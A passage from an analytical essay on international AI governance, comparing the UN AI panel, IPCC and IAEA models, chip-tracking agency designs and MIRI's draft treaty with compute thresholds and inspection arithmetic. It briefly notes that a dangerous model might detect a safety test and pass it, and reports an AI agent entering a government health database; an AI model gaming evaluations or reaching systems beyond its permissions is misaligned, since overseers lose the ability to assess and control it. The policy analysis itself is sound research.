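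Industry ties raise another concern. When the Assembly appointed them, Joëlle Barral worked for Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese was chief scientist at Salesforce. The report gives members' countries but not their employers, though it does name its donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. Disclosing industry ties seems better than excluding people who have them, because a panel without anyone from industry would know less about how companies build these systems.

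### Two other ways to write an assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the Bletchley meeting, not the UN. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Brazil and Kenya, nominated advisers for the 2026 edition. The advisers gave only technical feedback to the chair, Bengio, and the independent experts who wrote the report had the final say on its content (Bengio, 2026).

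That edition reached conclusions about loss of control and misuse similar to those of the UN panel. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since Bengio led both groups and the UN panel repeatedly cited the earlier report, including for the point that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill. The UN panel mostly adds breadth, covering topics such as farming, schools and languages. It describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

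The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives governments far more control. Scientists write the long chapters, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. Authors attend and can resist changes that contradict the chapters. The main strength of this method is that a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in treaty negotiations.

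But the method is slow and lets governments remove findings they dislike. The climate panel's sixth assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. In 2014, delegates cut charts of emissions by country income group from one summary, although the material stayed in the full report. Bengio mentioned the "political wrangling" over these summaries when he explained why the AI panel keeps science and policy apart.

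| | UN panel on AI | *International AI Safety Report* | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of authors** | Secretary-General proposes, Assembly appoints | Independent experts under a chair | Governments and observer organisations nominate, an elected bureau selects |
| **Governments' control of the text** | None | Comments only | Line-by-line approval of the summary |
| **Pace** | First report four months after the first meeting, then yearly | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Several years per full assessment |
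| **Main source of trust** | Members from every region, appointed by the Assembly | Expertise and freedom from government editing | Governments' own approval |
| **Main weakness** | No government has accepted the findings | Fewer countries had a part in it | Slow and open to political bargaining |

At the launch, an AFP journalist objected to Bengio that the climate panel had also spent its early years describing the science, and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that the UN had created the Dialogue for policy, and that scientists remain free to campaign outside the panel. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the result depends on the Dialogue.

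Line-by-line approval of a whole AI report would probably take too long to be useful. Governments could instead approve a single page of core findings each year, which would commit them to those findings without delaying the rest of the report. This would still require more goodwill than they showed in November.

### Geneva and the November vote

The panel's findings went to the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. Guterres had told governments not to wait and promised that the meeting would begin to turn science into "shared action", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Two days leave little time for that, since five-minute speeches from all 193 UN members would take 16 hours. The Dialogue also has no power to adopt binding rules.

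The Global Dialogue's main advantage is that every country can attend. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Many of them want to. In the General Assembly's annual debate in September, 128 delegations raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change.

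Two months later, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Abstentions do not count towards the result, so the draft won 58% of the counted votes. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on the UN's press release, dates the vote to November 25, although it was still the evening of November 24 in New York.

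EconoTimes reports that the draft backs the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and development, and that it covers support for the panel and the Dialogue. Yet at least 55 of the 57 states that voted against the draft had not opposed the panel's members in February. These states included Japan, which helps pay for the panel.

Their stated reasons had little to do with the panel's science. Ireland, on behalf of the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there began. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The United Kingdom noted the lack of consensus. The United States made a more substantive complaint, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

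Russia denied that the text duplicated existing work. Its deputy UN ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the vote as a victory for states that want a digital future without "diktat" from certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*). Some Western states may have been voting partly against Russia as the sponsor, though none gave that reason in the reported statements.

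The procedural complaints have a practical basis. The 2025 resolution settled what the panel and the Dialogue may do, and everyone went along with it. If a narrow majority can pass a new text about them each year, it can gradually change how the UN understands their job, and governments on the losing side will have a reason to ignore the results. Mexico seems to have shared this worry, since it voted in favour but asked the others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue.

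Zambia also abstained, but because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027.

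## An international agency on the nuclear model

The UN's panel and Dialogue can describe and discuss the dangers of AI, but neither can inspect a company's data centre. The best-known model for a body that could is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have checked nuclear facilities for more than half a century. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" often mean different things, so this section starts with what the agency does.

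### How nuclear safeguards work

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, contains the main promises that the IAEA checks. Countries without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them and in return may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep theirs and promise only to negotiate towards disarmament. Safeguards are the inspections, accounting and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

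A country begins by declaring what it has. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that each facility must measure its nuclear material and list the type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors then check whether the figures add up:

missing material = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors find 510 kg, 10 kg is missing, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb.

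The missing plutonium could also be a measurement error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and inspections, including some inspections at short notice.

Accounting can show that a country's declaration is correct, but the country may have left something out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how the IAEA treats correctness and completeness as separate questions. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. They can, for example, take swabs and soil samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

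About once a year, analysts compare what a country declared with what inspectors found and with outside evidence such as news reports, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec credits the system's success to this cross-checking, because analysts can detect a lie in one source by comparing it with the other two.

The IAEA cannot punish a country for breaking its safeguards agreement. If its board finds a violation, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those members are the same five countries that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons.

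### Two designs for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's rules and regulator met a minimum international standard, and national regulators would oversee the companies. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal excludes military AI. It is modelled on international arrangements for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering.

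Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, follows the nuclear model more closely. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards, monitor countries' compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. A separate Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, would prevent countries without a certified regulatory system from importing the most advanced chips. Each chip would have a unique identity in a registry, and auditors would randomly check who had it.

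Imagine a country with one strong AI company, a large car industry and no AI regulator.

Under the Trager design, the organisation refuses to certify the country. Member countries then block the company's chatbot, along with cars whose software the company's AI helped to write. This gives the carmakers a reason to demand a regulator or switch to AI from a certified country. If the government cannot afford enough inspectors, the organisation can offer to monitor companies on its behalf. Once certified, the country may have to enforce the same import ban against others, because members could make this a condition of certification. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, in which every country hopes that another will bear the cost. A government would need other governments' agreement to stop enforcing the ban.

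The ban is weakest at customs, where an officer can inspect a car but cannot tell which model wrote the code for its brakes. AI now writes so much software that the ban could in principle cover most of what a modern economy exports. This makes it a frightening threat, but one that is very hard to carry out accurately.

Under the Belfield design, the cars would sell as before and the AI company's existing data centre would keep running, but the company would receive no new chips. It could try to smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, so other governments would have to watch for large foreign customers at their own data centres. To get new chips legally, the country would have to regulate the company and let the agency check that regulation.

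This penalty, a ban on buying new chips, is easier to administer but takes longer to work. The company falls behind as competitors buy better chips, but better algorithms also let it do more with its old ones. A data centre that is too small to train a dangerous model today may be big enough in a few years. A chip ban would therefore delay a dangerous ability more reliably than prevent it.

If the uncertified country were the United States, other countries could hardly threaten to cut off its supply of advanced AI chips, because American companies design most of the world's supply. They could refuse American software, but at enormous cost to themselves. China is more exposed to a chip ban, but it has a huge domestic market and is building its own chip industry. Both designs work best on middle-sized countries that trade a lot, but most frontier AI comes from elsewhere.

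The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stops additional countries from getting nuclear weapons, and it required little of those that already had them. An AI agency, by contrast, would have to restrain those already ahead in AI from the start, because they will probably build the next dangerous system.

### What an inspector could count

Belfield's case for the analogy rests on the supply chain. Nuclear suppliers coordinate export controls on sensitive equipment, and each type has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A government would also struggle to hide the huge, expensive buildings needed to train a frontier model. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people.

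But chips are only one ingredient of a frontier system. The others are much less like uranium.

| | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can inspectors count it?** | Yes, by weight and isotope | Yes, by serial number | Barely, since copies can be anywhere | No |
| **Can someone copy it?** | No | No, and few factories can make more | Yes, in minutes | Yes, from a paper or from memory |
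| **How much is dangerous?** | A few kilograms, fixed by physics | Less each year, as algorithms improve | One copy, plus chips to run it | One good idea, plus chips to use it |
| **What can outsiders detect?** | Radiation and chemical traces | Buildings, power use and heat | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

Even a perfect record of every chip would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a fast connection of ten gigabits per second could transfer it in about 27 minutes.

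A model's abilities are even harder to account for. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but that AI abilities offer nothing equivalent to count or measure. Testing a model for dangerous abilities also requires skills close to those of the people who made it, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without being able to build a bomb.

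An agency could probably count chips and monitor large data centres, though it would need reliable technical checks on what the chips were doing. It could not account for weights or algorithms in the same way. Belfield accepts that the proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if companies learned to spread training across many small sites. The fall in compute costs suggests that algorithms are already improving significantly, which makes a chip agreement more valuable early than late.

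### Which of the IAEA's tools transfer

Instead of arguing about the analogy as a whole, Krawec went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses and looked for an AI version of each. The review considered technical difficulty, the need for international cooperation, who would be willing to use the tool and how soon they could start. It discusses three examples in detail:

- A database of public information about AI rates high. The IAEA has software that collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results by hand. Independent researchers could build something similar without a government's permission.
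- Voluntary reporting rates medium. Countries can send the IAEA extra trade data that no rule requires. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing their models' abilities and risks, and could add details of incidents and outside audits.
- A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre rates low, because it needs an agency with the power to demand one.

These ratings show how soon each tool could be copied, not how much good it would do. The tools that could be copied soonest tend to be the ones that would least hinder a cheat. A company can leave an embarrassing incident out of a voluntary report, and a database of public information would not have revealed the Hugging Face break-in before Hugging Face announced it. The IAEA's database is valuable largely because analysts can compare it with compulsory declarations and inspectors' findings, which barely exist for AI.

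Many of the agency's remaining tools measure nuclear material directly and are of little use for software. Krawec takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" is a good idea, and recommends starting with the database and an international programme of research on verification. These steps are sensible but modest. They would give a future agency something to work with, but would not constrain anyone.

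### What happens when inspectors find a violation

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) examines three cases in which a country came under suspicion. The Iran case involves the IAEA, while the Syria and Russia cases involve the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the treaty against chemical weapons and has a structure similar to the IAEA's.

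Iran built secret nuclear facilities, which Iranian opponents of the government exposed in August 2002. The IAEA investigated and eventually reported the country to the Security Council, which first imposed sanctions in December 2006. Sanctions led to negotiations and a deal that took effect in 2016, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, but the other parties continued to support the deal.

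Iran later enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing. Iran then restricted the inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. Inspection had worked reasonably well as long as governments supported the agreement behind it.

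The OPCW found Syria in violation and suspended some of its membership rights in 2021. Russia, an ally of Syria, blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the organisation opened no official investigation. The OPCW can carry out "challenge inspections" at 12 hours' notice, but no member asked for one in the treaty's first 25 years.

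These cases change the calculation in the earlier two-state example, where an agreement held if the chance of detecting a cheat in time to respond was at least one third. If inspectors catch 80% of violations but other countries act on only 40% of those, the chance that a violation is both caught and acted on is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the agreement narrowly fails. Better inspections alone could raise that chance to at most 40%.

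The nuclear process was also slow. Iran's first UN sanctions came 52 months after the exposure. At the rate in the UN panel's report, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete would double about 11 times in that period, growing more than 2,000-fold. That extrapolation is too crude to take literally, but an AI agency couldn't rely on a process that takes four years.

An AI agency that referred violations to the Security Council would also be subject to the veto, which the United States and China both hold. The Trager design partly avoids this problem because members' own laws would impose the trade penalties without a Council vote. That would make the penalties harder to block, but someone would still have to withdraw the certificate, and governments would lobby hard over that decision.

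Wasil draws a fairly hopeful lesson from this uneven record. An AI agreement may not have to last forever, since its purpose could be to give researchers time to work out how to control advanced systems. Ten years of imperfect compliance might be very valuable if researchers used them well.

### The companies ask for a brake

In June 2026 the two leading American developers both called for international coordination that could slow them down. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development while safety research and institutions caught up. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said this would be hard because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, their ingredients have many ordinary uses, and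 everyone would have a strong incentive to defect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

Four days later, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI had already backed a global body that the United States would lead and that would include China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

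In the same statement, OpenAI names an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals and expects AI to do a significant part of its research by March 2028. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI believes that it cannot safely stop alone, but they also let it call for a way to slow AI development while speeding that development up. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* noted that both companies were expected to go public within the year, which raised doubts about whether they would put safety before shareholders. Neither company's statement was binding. The statements' main political effect was to make it harder for governments to dismiss an agency as something the industry could never accept.

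### The September call

On September 21, after the summer's break-ins, Finland and Norway published an appeal to other governments. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa also signed.

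The text asks companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". It asks governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds of ability.

This is much less than an IAEA, because the signatories promise only to explore an institution and the text mentions no inspectors or penalties. Convening governments when a model crosses a threshold would be useful only if they agreed that it had, and the safety institutes' joint tests suggest that such agreement would be hard to reach. But a vague text can attract more support than a detailed one. By September 25 the number of countries had risen to 26, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*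 (2026).

The United States and China were not among the signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on September 22 that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed either. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

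Even without the absentees, the signatories have leverage. The EU can restrict access to its market. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands controls one of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain that Belfield describes. Using that control against the United States would be extraordinary, however, and the call contains no hint of this.

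### The Security Council and the American refusal

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting of ministers on frontier AI on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France argued that AI was a matter of international security because it was spreading expertise that could help people carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks. Australia's prime minister gave an example the same day, disclosing that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

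Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had told the Council much the same a year earlier. In the American view, national sovereignty and free enterprise produce better technology than international bureaucracy, and a central authority could hold back innovation or help governments that want to control their citizens.

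The United States also has interests that don't depend on this philosophy. It has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so a world inspectorate would spend most of its time in American data centres. Foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets there, or pass them to a rival. Because of this worry, Trager and colleagues keep international staff away from companies as far as possible. Their design might suit the US government better than an agency modelled on the IAEA would, but it still requires a foreign body to judge American law.

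China took the opposite side at the meeting. It has supported an international AI institution within the UN framework since 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China says that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that a few countries and companies should not monopolise it. It also objects to exclusive blocs and to restrictions on the supply of technology, mainly meaning American controls on chip exports.

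That position is easier to hold while the United States is certain to refuse. A UN body with many members friendly to China would raise China's standing and might weaken the export controls. Supporting an institution in general also doesn't commit China to admitting inspectors to its data centres. Beijing would find Belfield's agreement particularly hard to accept, because it builds on the export controls that China wants to end. Still, the United States objects to the authority of an international body and China to unequal access to chips, so a bargain that kept inspection national and offered chips in return for compliance would at least address both complaints.

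In November some governments and companies settled for something narrower. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the 9th, commits to AI that is safe and "widely available to all". According to Teige's *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (2026), participants in Paris, including some of the largest AI companies, pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. They can do both without creating an agency.

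### Why poorer countries are wary

Many governments fear that safety rules will become a pretext for excluding them, and nuclear history gives them reason to. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with the help of technology supplied for peaceful use, the exporting countries formed a group to coordinate their controls. Countries outside the group complained that suppliers were deciding who could develop. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that export controls belong to these states and not to the IAEA, and chip controls would likewise belong to the supplier states and not to an AI agency. A country could satisfy the AI agency and still be refused chips by a supplier.

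Certification could also penalise poor countries. A government with few AI specialists may fail because it cannot staff a regulator, even if no company on its territory could build anything dangerous. Supporters of strict rules answer that exemptions create havens, and that poorer countries would suffer from an AI-assisted pandemic as much as anyone. Both points are fair, and the September call tries to accommodate them by proposing that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted testing, though it does not say who would pay.

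The IAEA has responded by offering members something in return. Its technical cooperation programme gives members in good standing equipment and training for uses such as cancer treatment. The agency also keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose fuel supply fails for political reasons. An AI agency could similarly guarantee computing power to certified countries.

It could also exempt small buyers. A university that orders 1,000 chips would have at most 0.01% of the ten million or more that Belfield expects a frontier training run to need by 2030. The registry would still have to record the sale, because a company could assemble a large cluster from many small orders. The exemption would also have to shrink as algorithms improved.

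## A draft treaty against superintelligence, and how compliance would be checked

The agencies that Trager and Belfield propose would regulate frontier AI but let companies keep building it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, want governments to stop companies from building it. They believe that superintelligence, AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

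Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The MIRI draft is much more detailed, particularly about how rival countries could check on each other.

### What the draft would ban

The main limits are compute thresholds.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
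| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The treaty would ban training new models with 10²⁴ FLOP or more, a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have been illegal. Companies could keep running their existing models and could get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The researchers would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

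To enforce these limits, governments would need to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a well-funded university laboratory but very few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update the register every 90 days, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

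The draft also restricts research, since better methods would let people build a dangerous model with less compute. The restrictions cover research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Work on drug discovery or climate models could continue freely if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

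### Who would decide and enforce

An Executive Council would run the treaty by consensus. At first, its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under the council would keep the register, monitor training and adjust the thresholds. Either country could veto that body's decisions.

Members would normally respond to a violation with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and what would make them stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence.

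The consensus rule is a serious weakness because it would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for the veto by having each of the two countries run its own verification effort, with help from its intelligence agencies and all the data that the technical body collects. But the two most important members would then restrain each other largely through spying and threats, while the treaty's institutions would mainly restrain everyone else.

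Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful AI, end America's technological lead, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and create powers that governments could abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore describes a gradual route. The two governments would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together.

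### A conditional alternative

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which frontier development could continue unless testers found an unacceptable risk. The earlier proposals it reviews set compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, which suggests how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. The proposed treaty would have AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold rather than fix it in the text.

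Public testing institutes would examine each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause its development. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute they used.

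This treaty would burden governments much less, and it builds on institutes that already exist. Its weakness is that it relies on tests, which Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge are immature. They quote the UK institute's own view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A dangerous model might detect a test and pass it, or might already exist by the time the institutes agreed that it was dangerous. The MIRI draft would avoid the need for that judgement about large new models by banning their training.

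The two treaties would also need different kinds of inspection. Testers under the conditional treaty would examine a small number of very large projects in depth. MIRI's inspectors would often need to learn less about each model, but they would have to find clusters worth half a million dollars anywhere in the world.

### How quickly inspectors would have to act

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. A training run might make use of 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The time it takes to reach the ban is then

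time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴).

This gives about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, for 16 chips and 2.5 × 10⁵ seconds, or about three days, for 10,000 chips. The next table adds the time needed for 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold at which California's law starts to apply, and the draft's schedule for finding clusters.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | When governments should have found all such clusters |
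|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9½ months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 9½ months | 79 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for reaching the banned amount of training computation, such as two years with 16 chips and 1.2 days with 10,000. They assume a violator would use faster, less precise arithmetic.

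A large illegal training run that took three days would finish before the treaty's procedures allowed an inspection. When one member accuses another, the accused country has five days to explain itself, and after the Council approves an inspection, it has another 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors would therefore rarely catch a large illegal run in progress. They would have to find the chips before the run began, and at the very largest data centres they would need to be on site before the treaty took effect.

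A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 methods would probably not be dangerous, but the researchers set the ban low to leave a margin. If someone hid 10,000 chips to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, other countries would have more than nine months to find them.

Small clusters are slow but hard to find. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100s, but its appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100. Honest governments would probably miss the 120-day legal deadline, and a dishonest one could give the same excuse for clusters it had deliberately left unregistered.

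Cheats may also find it easier to start from an existing model. Running at the same speed, 16 chips could exceed the limit on further training (10²³ FLOP) in six months. Many capable models are available to download, so a cheat would not need to steal one.

### Why the thresholds would have to fall

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after three years what would have taken 27 times as much at the start. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the ban after *n* years would have to fall to

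10²⁴ ÷ 3ⁿ FLOP.

It would reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, after about 4.2 years.

The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would drop to about five after one year and less than one after three. Most consumer PCs have a tenth to a third of an H100's capacity, so after about four years governments would have to monitor home computers. The researchers oppose such monitoring and doubt that it would be possible.

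Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed to about one-seventh. A similar discovery after the treaty took effect could make its thresholds obsolete before inspectors noticed.

The best argument for restricting research as well as chips is that it could slow the fall of the ban's compute threshold. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the threshold would take about 11 years to fall to 10²² FLOP instead of four.

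Newer chips could also make cheating harder to detect. The register counts computing capacity, so a chip four times as fast as an H100 counts as four H100s. But a cheater would need only 2,500 of these chips to match the capacity of 10,000 H100s, and they would fit in a smaller building and might use less electricity.

Some gains in ability don't come from large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model spend more compute on each problem when people use it. The MIRI draft largely permits the use of existing models. MIRI judged in August 2025 that those models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the path to superintelligence by doing research. That judgement now looks outdated, since Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up its own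 development. A treaty signed now would have to control what companies use their models for, which is harder to check than whether they are training new ones.

### Following the chips

Verifying compliance means finding the chips and then establishing what they are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Data centres are harder to find now that many small sites can act together as one large one, whereas most advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories.

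Inspectors would begin at those factories and at the companies that make the chips' memory. They would record each new chip and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to its installation in a declared facility. This would expose a company that diverted new chips to a secret project, but would miss chips that had disappeared before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure could fill ten hidden data centres of 10,000 chips each. China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspectors.

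A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded request and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then reply in its place.

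### Finding and entering data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 draws 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and the power lines and substations that supply it are visible in satellite images. Intelligence agencies could probably also find a cluster of 10,000, which draws 7 megawatts. But 16 chips draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car.

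Power use also cannot show what a building is for. A state could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all smelters. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms, which can themselves destroy an agreement, as the earlier two-state example showed.

An inspector inside a building can tell at once whether it is a data centre. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install cameras and seals so that nobody removes the chips later. Inspections catch undeclared chips at a known address but not at one that nobody suspects. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections per country each year, and the country under inspection must approve the inspectors. Inspectors could see military equipment or trade secrets,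 so the draft would give them less physical access to sensitive sites and rely more on instruments there.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the computing the chips could have done with what their owner reports. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ useful operations a year. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take up 0.8% of that. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time, and for more than 99.9% in a data centre ten times larger. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants.

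Inspectors can check the owner's account by repeating some of the work. The owner keeps a log and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the training at random, run them again on other computers and see whether they get the same result. If a tenth of the stretches in the log were false, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰).

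But a cheater may design code and data that look legitimate when inspectors repeat only part of the work. The inspectors also need access to the code, the data and the model, which are a company's most valuable secrets, so both sides would have to trust the computers that repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart call this a tall order.

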